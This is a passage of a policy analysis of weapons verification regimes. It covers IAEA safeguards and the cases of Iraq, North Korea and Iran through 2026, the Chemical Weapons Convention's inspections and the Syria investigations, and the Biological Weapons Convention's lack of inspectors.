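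The agency makes up for this by watching the places where plutonium could leave. It puts detectors on the pipes, cameras at the exits and seals on the stores, and at the largest plants it keeps inspectors on site whenever the plant is running. A thief would have to hide the loss in the measurement error and also get the material past the equipment. This is a reasonable system, but confidence in such a plant rests mainly on surveillance rather than on the accounts. The agency estimates, for planning purposes, that a state could turn pure plutonium into bomb parts within weeks, so even an immediate alarm would give diplomats very little time.

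### Iraq, and a wider right to look

Safeguards of this kind depend on what the state declares, and Iraq showed that this was a weakness. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found nothing missing. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha close to the ones they had been visiting. After invading Kuwait, it had also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the fuel they had been checking.

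NTI (2021), an American organization that works on nuclear risks, attributes the failure to rules that limited inspectors to certain areas of declared facilities. The IAEA concluded that its checks on declared material had worked, but that it was badly equipped to find anything a state had hidden. The clean reports may also have reassured other governments.

Inspections in Iraq were much more successful after the 1991 Gulf War than before it, because the Security Council had united against a defeated country and kept sanctions on it. Inspectors were able to dismantle the nuclear weapons programme. They returned in late 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. Despite this finding, the United States, the Council's most powerful member, invaded with its allies within two weeks. American investigators later concluded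 that the programme had ended in 1991, which supported the IAEA's finding.

The failure before 1991 led to a change in design. In 1993 the agency began a review, Programme 93+2, and soon found that it needed no new law to use satellite pictures or take dust samples at declared sites. Other improvements needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the Board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must give information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and about related research and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and may take samples elsewhere if they think it necessary.

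The protocol also allows inspectors to conclude, after a longer evaluation, that all of a state's material stayed in peaceful use, which the agency calls the broader conclusion. Without the protocol, they can conclude this only about the material the state has declared.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements on 30 June 2025, 144 of which also had the protocol in force. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the 47 that did not. According to the EU (2026), Guinea and Somalia brought the protocol into force in 2026, and the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63. The agency has therefore given this stronger assurance for only a little over half of the states that have accepted the protocol.

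Three quarters of states have adopted the protocol in under thirty years, which is a good result for a voluntary text, but the selection problem applies because a state with nothing to hide gives up little by signing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some states accept the protocol because other countries require it in return for nuclear trade. In those cases it may well change behaviour. A state that wants a bomb can decline, or accept the protocol and drop it later, as Iran did. Other governments can at least learn something from a refusal, which was not possible under the old system.

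### Money and inspectors

The agency is small for its duties. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, with no increase even for inflation. Voluntary contributions and other sources bring the total to €759 million. About 2,500 people work at the agency, and most of them do work other than inspections, such as advising on reactor safety or cancer treatment.

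The safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023 and spent €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million from other contributions. The IAEA counts over 275 inspectors in a core group, while heise online's headline figure is 350, which may include staff who inspect only part of the time. Inspectors carried out 3,136 checks in the field that year at some 1,367 facilities and other locations. These took 14,302 days, or about 52 days per inspector based on the IAEA's figure of 275.

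The agency's workload is growing faster than its budget. Between 2010 and 2023 the quantity of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 37%. The agency has responded by ranking the ways each state could get material for a bomb. It checks routes that would take two years or less more often than those that would take over five, and it also checks routes more often if they use more sensitive material. This is sensible, though it relies on the agency's estimate of how quickly a state could build a secret plant.

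Late payment is a more immediate problem. According to an EU statement on the agency's accounts for 2025, members still owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, nearly a third of that year's bill and more than ever before.

### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992, although the treaty allowed only eighteen months. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Dust samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. The IAEA asked to visit two waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

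A party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, stating what the events are. Nobody else has to agree that they are extraordinary, and the withdrawal clause does not prevent a state from leaving while inspectors are accusing it of cheating.

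The three-month notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty was useful in 1993. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal, with China abstaining. The United States opened direct talks, and on 11 June, a day before the notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. It left the IAEA itself a year later, but according to Policy Commons, the agency held that this did not end North Korea's safeguards agreement. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

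The freeze held for eight years, during which the plants produced no plutonium. But the inspectors watched only the frozen plants, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had used up all but one day of its notice in 1993.

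The other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never formally settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council took no binding action until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. China was reluctant to punish a neighbour whose collapse it feared, and the United States was about to invade Iraq.

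In North Korea, inspectors used a few swabs of dust to expose a false declaration within months, and monitoring kept the plutonium plants closed for as long as the 1994 deal lasted. Governments made that deal and ended it. Better drafting probably could not have made China and the United States act together in 2003, though it might have given them more time.

Since then governments have proposed several ways of making it harder to leave:

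- The Security Council should meet automatically when any state gives notice, to judge whether its reasons are serious.
- A state should remain responsible for breaches that it committed before leaving.
- A state should have to return the nuclear equipment it acquired as a member, or keep it under inspection permanently.

Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, argued that no state should be able to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2009 the Security Council promised to deal promptly with any notice of withdrawal and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to reserve the right in their contracts to take back nuclear material and equipment.

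Many non-aligned states oppose going beyond this. They argue that withdrawal is a sovereign right, and that restricting it by interpretation would amount to amending the treaty without the required votes. They also object that the five nuclear-armed members want new duties for everyone else without having met their own duty to work towards disarmament. Both objections have some merit. The continued-responsibility rule, at least, is uncontroversial because it already follows from the general law of treaties.

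The return of equipment looks the most useful of the three, since exporters can agree to it without amending the NPT. It would reduce the incentive to join, acquire the technology and then leave. But it would have done little about North Korea, which had built its main plutonium reactor itself. The automatic meeting would take little effort and is worth having, but the Council took up the question in 1993 without one, and disagreement among its members stopped it ten years later.

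### Iran since the 2015 deal

Iran's case has tested the system's detection, inspection and enforcement. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003, then stopped in February 2006 when the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions over the next four years.

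In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, the level a power reactor needs, to hold no more than 300 kg of it, and to let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also began applying the Additional Protocol again on 16 January 2016. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions. The IAEA estimated that the extra monitoring and the protocol together cost it only €10.4 million a year.

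The deal addressed Baruch's problem in an unusual way. If a party complained that Iran had broken its promises, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, but no member could block their return alone.

The clause dealt with cheating by Iran, but the United States left the deal first. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw and impose "the highest level of economic sanction", as quoted by ABC 17 News. The agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump objected to the terms, including their expiry dates. Verification can show that a party is complying with a deal, but it can't make a government accept the terms. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped applying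 the protocol and the extra monitoring. That year it also began enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from the 90% typical of weapons.

Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants and knew how much uranium was there, but they were far less sure about the rest of the country. In May 2025 the agency published an assessment of several places where it suspected undeclared nuclear work. According to NonPro Archive (2025), the assessment found that the places had belonged to an undeclared, organized programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had cleaned up sites and barred experienced inspectors. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement.

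Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in nine days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that no inspector has seen the plant and that the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

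The IAEA said it had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran for their safety by the end of June 2025. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and in September the two sides reached an agreement in Cairo. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but had not entered the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used the clause in the 2015 deal that restores the old UN sanctions. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) treats those sanctions as back in effect, while Russia and China deny that they are. The clause formally bypassed the Security Council veto, but Russia and China, both permanent members, can still decline to carry out the sanctions.

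The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead, but they mostly did not. In September China and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Iranian non-proliferation, and in October Grossi was asking the Council for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

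The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to verify that figure since the bombing in June 2025, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. The agency counts 25 kg as enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for a little over ten, which agrees with Grossi's own estimate. The only inspections in the last quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

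Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. It has also asked the agency to keep its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. These concerns have substance because states accept inspectors partly to reassure their rivals and so avoid attack, and that benefit looks doubtful to a government that was bombed while inspectors were in the country. Iran may also fear that an attacker would use an accurate inventory to choose targets.

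Legally, the case against Iran is still the stronger. The EU points out that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. Iran had also been withholding answers about its past work for years before anyone attacked it.

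Until June 2025, inspections gave the world a precise and credible measurement of the Iranian stockpile, despite what Iran withheld. Iran's restrictions had already narrowed what inspectors could see, but the war broke the continuity of knowledge. The agency could not prevent the attacks, and the Security Council has not been able to agree on how to get inspectors back in.

Iran remains a party to the NPT. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said in November that Iran would meet its obligations for as long as it remained a party, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, the three-month notice period would start with the agency unable to say where the uranium is.

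## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

Diplomats long treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but not their production. In 1968 Britain proposed splitting the subject, because a ban on biological weapons looked easier to agree on. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. They did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) until 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

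The chemical and biological weapons treaties both prohibit making, acquiring and stockpiling a class of weapon, and both require states to destroy what they have. Nearly every state has joined both, with 193 in the chemical treaty and 189 in the biological one (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). But only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The two treaties are the closest match in arms control for testing what inspectors add, though germs and chemicals differ in ways that affect inspection.

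### What chemical inspectors check

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any poison counts as one if somebody means to harm people with it, but a factory may legally hold the same substance in reasonable amounts for peaceful work. The definition therefore covers chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, and poisons not yet invented. Because inspectors can't measure intentions, negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, ranked by danger and by how much ordinary industry needs them. A further category covers factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these factories could switch to making nerve agents.

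Inspectors made 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025. The table gives the number in each group, from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Group | What belongs in it | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with almost no use except as weapons | Sarin, a nerve agent | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with modest commercial uses that are a short step from a weapon | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 49 |
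| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk but that could serve as weapons or ingredients | Phosgene, used in plastics | 10 |
| Other plants | Factories making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | Urea, a fertilizer | 130 |

Each member declares its relevant plants every year, with what they make and roughly how much. Inspectors then check that a plant matches its declaration and isn't making anything on Schedule 1. At most plants they give five days' notice and have a day on site. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and may take samples.

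The "other plants" group is by far the largest, with more than 4,000 sites. At 130 inspections a year, each plant has roughly a 3% chance of a visit in any one year and a 28% chance over ten years. A government might well accept those odds, and routine inspection has never publicly exposed a secret weapons programme. Inspection probably helps mainly by pushing cheats out of legitimate industry. A government that can't be sure its fertilizer factories will escape a visit has to build a separate plant, which costs more and is easier for foreign intelligence services to notice.

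According to the OPCW, its members approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The total is less than a fifth of the IAEA's regular budget. The OPCW's budget funds 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) gives 241 a year as the norm before the pandemic, so the plan would only return inspections to that level by 2027. In March 2026 the Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several member states could prevent staff from completing that year's inspections.

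### Managed access and the challenge inspection

Chemical companies had good reason to worry about inspectors, who could learn trade secrets from the temperature of a reactor or the label on a drum. Armies worry too, since inspectors looking for nerve gas might see a secret aircraft.

The CWC provides for managed access, which lets the host control how inspectors get the information they need. The host may remove sensitive papers from an office, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the test of a sample to whether a listed chemical is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to find another way to address their concerns about anything it has hidden. If inspectors suspect that a covered tank holds sarin, for example, the host might let them test a wipe from its outlet valve with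 an instrument that reports only whether sarin is present. British officials developed much of this approach in the 1980s by staging practice inspections at their own military sites.

The organization also has strict rules for protecting the information inspectors bring back, which its deputy head described in the *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). These rules helped persuade industry to support the treaty, and the main American chemical trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997. The association also had a commercial motive. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty, so American firms would have lost customers if the United States had not joined.

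Managed access matters most in challenge inspections. Any member can ask the Director-General to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. While the inspectors wait, they may watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.

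No state has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years, even though the United States has repeatedly accused other members of cheating. This may be because a challenge can backfire. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site is being used to cheat, and inspectors would find the evidence half of the time if it is. Its challenge then has a 35% chance of success (0.7 × 0.5). In the other 65% of cases, the inspectors report finding nothing. An observer who was also 70% sure beforehand should still be 54% sure of guilt, but the accused government would present the report as an acquittal. The accuser may also have revealed how its spies found the site, and can expect a challenge in return.

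American law weakened the procedure further. The act implementing the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate required that no sample leave the country for analysis. Other states are unlikely to accept stricter terms. The right to request a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can observe that. It has probably become a weaker deterrent because no government has used it in three decades.

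### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight members, including the United States, Russia and India, declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. While the destruction plants ran, inspectors stayed on site and checked each batch against the declaration. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, with extensions possible until 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

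The two countries with the largest stockpiles therefore missed the final deadline by five and eleven years. The other members responded with extra reporting and site visits instead of penalties, which was sensible because both countries were plainly trying to finish.

Some of this destruction would have happened without the treaty. The US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts. India is better evidence of the treaty's influence. It had long denied having chemical weapons, but it declared more than 1,000 tonnes when the CWC came into force and destroyed them under inspection by 2009. Without a treaty that required a declaration and inspections to verify it, India would have had little reason to admit it had the weapons.

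Japan is still destroying the chemical weapons it left in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 it has declared, or about 86%.

### The removal of José Bustani

The first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. Members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, demanded that he go, accusing him of bad management and of acting without consulting members. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the CWC, which would have sent chemical inspectors there while Washington was building its case for war. He has always maintained that this was the real reason for the demand.

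A motion against him failed in the Executive Council that March. The United States then called a special session of all members, which dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. About a third of the membership had voted for dismissal. In 2003 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. By then members had appointed a successor.

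The CWC forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government and obliges members not to try to influence him, but neither rule protected Bustani. The organization had money troubles in 2001, so the complaint about management wasn't obviously invented, but the tribunal found the stated grounds too vague to justify dismissing the head of an independent agency. The episode fits Lall's finding that independence in practice differs from independence in a statute. Staff could also see that they might lose their jobs if they annoyed the largest contributor.

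### Syria, from accession to the fall of Assad

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb President Bashar al-Assad's forces. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria agreed to join the OPCW and hand over its chemicals under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes. Syria acceded to the CWC on 14 September.

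Ships carried the last of Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014, and plants abroad have since destroyed all of them, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production sites. This was a good result in the middle of a civil war, and it owed more to the threat of bombing than to the treaty's terms.

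Syria had not declared everything, and its forces soon began dropping cylinders of chlorine on rebel areas. In 2014 the organization sent a fact-finding team, which was authorized to determine whether an attack had involved chemicals but not who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the organization and the UN to identify those responsible. The joint team blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas.

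Russia, Assad's ally, attacked the team's methods, pointing out that its investigators had never gone to Khan Shaykhun. The criticism had some merit, although the town was dangerous to visit. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three resolutions that would have extended the team's mandate, and the investigation closed.

Other governments then took the question to the CWC's Conference of the States Parties, where no country has a veto. Each member has one vote, and the conference decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting when it can't reach consensus. In June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to have the organization's own staff identify attackers in Syria. Their team has since published five reports. In the latest, from January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder that struck a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016,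 injuring 35 people.

China dislikes this turn towards voting. China Daily (2025) quotes the head of the Chinese delegation, Wang Daxue, complaining that politics is eroding a tradition of consensus. An organization that often outvotes a large minority may lose that minority's cooperation. But in this case, requiring consensus would have given Syria itself a veto.

In their first report, in 2020, the investigators blamed Syria's air force for three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its vote and other rights, the first such penalty for any member, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Assad's government lost little, since a state already deceiving an organization has limited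 use for a vote there. By 2026 staff had identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration and settled only seven.

### Syria since December 2024

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's Director-General went to Damascus two months later with a nine-point plan, as Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reported, and staff began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects that over 100 others may have been part of its chemical weapons program.

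In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites, along with thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In August staff verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty (The Algemeiner, *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). In November inspectors found more suspect equipment (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Then, on 23 November, the Syrian minister in charge, Raed al-Saleh, announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

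The work has been difficult even with cooperation. In January 2026 a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that it had asked the authorities to leave in place, but the cylinders were gone. Officials at first did not know where they were, then reported that someone had taken them to a scrapyard and destroyed them in December. The government opened an investigation. That spring, fighting in the region forced staff to suspend work for several weeks. Funding is also tight. For 2026 the members budgeted about €440,000 for the Syria mission and expected voluntary contributions to cover most of its cost.

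The treaty, the inspectors' legal powers and most of the suspicions were the same in 2023 as in 2026, but Syria's government had changed. Inspectors made more progress in fourteen months with a willing government than in the previous ten years with an obstructive one, which is strong evidence that a legal right of access depends on a host government willing to grant it. The earlier work was still useful. Staff had recorded inconsistencies in Syria's declaration since 2014, and the weapons found in 2026 proved them right to doubt it. By keeping the file open, they gave other governments a reason not to accept Assad's account.

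On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure demanded of it first, and in May it had not completed any. The Council could still restore the rights because members had agreed in November 2025 to let it take progress into account. That change was reasonable, since the government that had incurred the penalty no longer existed.

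### Attacks outside Syria

The 2018 vote gave staff a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria. Elsewhere, each investigation of that kind needs a new decision by the members. Arias told the Council in March 2026 that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, and that no state had sent a sufficiently substantiated request. Teams went to Ukraine at the government's invitation and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty prohibits as a method of warfare. They did not say who had used it.

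In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a South American frog. Toxins fall under both treaties. Arias replied that any poison used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its source, and passed the governments' letters to the members. Punishment came from outside the organization. That July, Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Navalny case and the 2018 nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in England, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

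### A ban that relied on trust

The BWC's core ban also depends on purpose. States may hold germs and toxins only in types and quantities they can justify for peaceful work, including vaccines and other defences. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The treaty created no inspectors or organization, and it does not require states to make declarations.

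Governments accepted a biological weapons ban without inspectors partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, after advisers concluded that germs were too slow and unpredictable to add much to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union, whose signature mattered most, was refusing intrusive inspection in arms control generally and would probably not have signed a stronger treaty.

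The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, became one of its three depositary states, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, hid much of the work behind vaccine and drug research, and tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions but had no effective way to pursue them, because the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council inquiry. Scientists from the programme who defected in 1989 and 1992 described it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

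### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995, governments negotiated an addition to the BWC that would have given it an organization. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. The organization's staff would have visited a random selection of declared sites, followed up on odd answers in the declarations and investigated suspected breaches.

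On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, and that more drafting would not fix it. He gave three main reasons:

- It would not catch cheats, because visits would go to declared sites.
- It would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk.
- It would weaken the export controls through which Western states keep sensitive equipment from suspect buyers.

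The objection about cheats is correct, but it applies just as much to routine visits under the CWC, which the United States had accepted four years earlier. As with chemical weapons, the negotiators' answer was to back up the visits with investigations of undeclared sites.

Trade secrets were a stronger reason. A chemical company's advantage often lies in its process, which it can hide under managed access by covering equipment with a sheet. A biotechnology firm's most valuable asset may be a living strain, and one cell on a cotton swab is enough to grow more. American drug companies opposed routine visits, which the chemical companies had supported. Biodefence was harder still to open to inspection, because an enemy could learn from a list of the diseases a country is studying which ones it can't yet treat.

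Another motive may have been to avoid awkward questions from inspectors about secret American projects, which the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. They included copying a Soviet germ bomblet and building a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to see how easily somebody else could do it. The government considered the projects defensive and legal.

The concern about export controls was real, since Iran and others did want the protocol to loosen them, but it looks like the easiest one to bargain over. The American refusal probably spared several governments from stating their own objections. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and formal talks on verification never resumed.

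### The biological convention in 2026

The BWC instead has a four-person support unit that organizes meetings and collects paperwork on a budget of roughly $2 million a year. Since 1987 members have been supposed to report annually on their high-security laboratories, biodefence work and unusual outbreaks, but until recently fewer than half did so. Nobody checks the reports, and many are not public.

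The complaint procedure has been seriously tested once. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories on Ukrainian soil. A special meeting of the treaty's members reached no conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it, while three Council members voted against and ten abstained. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, but there was no permanent technical staff to investigate it.

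In December 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a result. In December 2024 it nearly agreed to create new bodies for scientific advice and cooperation. The politics have changed a little since 2001. In September 2025 President Trump promised an American-led effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. But when the group met again in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

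Meanwhile, the list of issues to cover keeps growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, adds attacks on farming and on materials to the risks from AI. A longer agenda will be harder to finish for a group that needs unanimity.

### How much of the gap is design

The case for design begins with evidence that visitors can detect a germ weapons programme. In January 1991, after the first defection, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up and stuck to a cover story, but the visitors still saw a chamber for testing the explosive release of germs, and a staff member at one institute let slip that they were working on smallpox. The experts left convinced that the programme existed. A year later the American biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk and plotted where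 the victims had been on the day of the release. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory, which ruled out contaminated meat as the cause. The team had no special powers and needed only permission to visit and some patience, so earlier access could have settled the matter more than a decade sooner.

Supporters of inspection can also point out that verifying a chemical weapons ban once looked as hopeless as verifying a biological one, because pesticide plants resemble nerve agent plants and companies feared for their trade secrets. Managed access resolved most of these problems, and there is no obvious reason vaccine makers could not accept similar rules.

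The opposing argument is that living organisms multiply, so an inspector would learn very little even from records in perfect order. Nuclear inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out because uranium doesn't multiply. A million bacteria weigh about a millionth of a gram. If they double every 30 minutes, 30 doublings turn them into about a kilogram in 15 hours, given a large enough tank and enough nutrients. A state could therefore destroy its entire stock before inspectors came and replace it within days of their leaving.

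Inspectors can also learn less from biological samples than from chemical ones. Sarin breaks down into a substance that has no innocent source and can last for years. In Syria, decaying barrels that had been buried still yielded a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product in 2025. Anthrax, by contrast, lives naturally in soil in many countries, and vaccine laboratories have legitimate reasons to keep it.

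This makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 10,000 laboratories could make a biological weapon and five are doing so. Inspectors visit them all, catch half of the guilty and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent. They end up with about 200 innocent suspects and two or three guilty ones, so only about one suspect in eighty is guilty. If a test for sarin residue gave a false positive at only one innocent site in 10,000, and the other numbers stayed the same, about seven in ten suspects would be guilty.

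Iraq after 1991 is a fair test of intrusive inspection, because UN inspectors could go anywhere. They visited Al Hakam, which Iraq passed off as an animal feed factory, but needed four years to establish that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. They found out through paperwork showing that Iraq had imported some 39 tonnes of the nutrients that bacteria grow on, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes. Intrusive inspection eventually worked, but it was slow, and Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions.

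The record of use is also a reason not to give inspectors too much credit. Armies and assassins have used chemical weapons many times since 1997, while confirmed biological attacks by states since 1975 are hard to find. The biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, has probably had the easier job so far. Chlorine drives people out of cellars within minutes and can be targeted at one street, whereas an epidemic arrives days later and may spread to the attacker's own side.

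That may not last. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, describes how a journalist obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order in 2006 and MIT researchers ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus in 2024. Berman wants states to require DNA manufacturers to screen orders and customers, and suggests that large economies could refuse market access to firms that don't. Like the rule on tanker ballast tanks, this puts the check at a point that few people can avoid and that is easy to inspect. Desktop machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory make this check less effective unless their makers build in screening.

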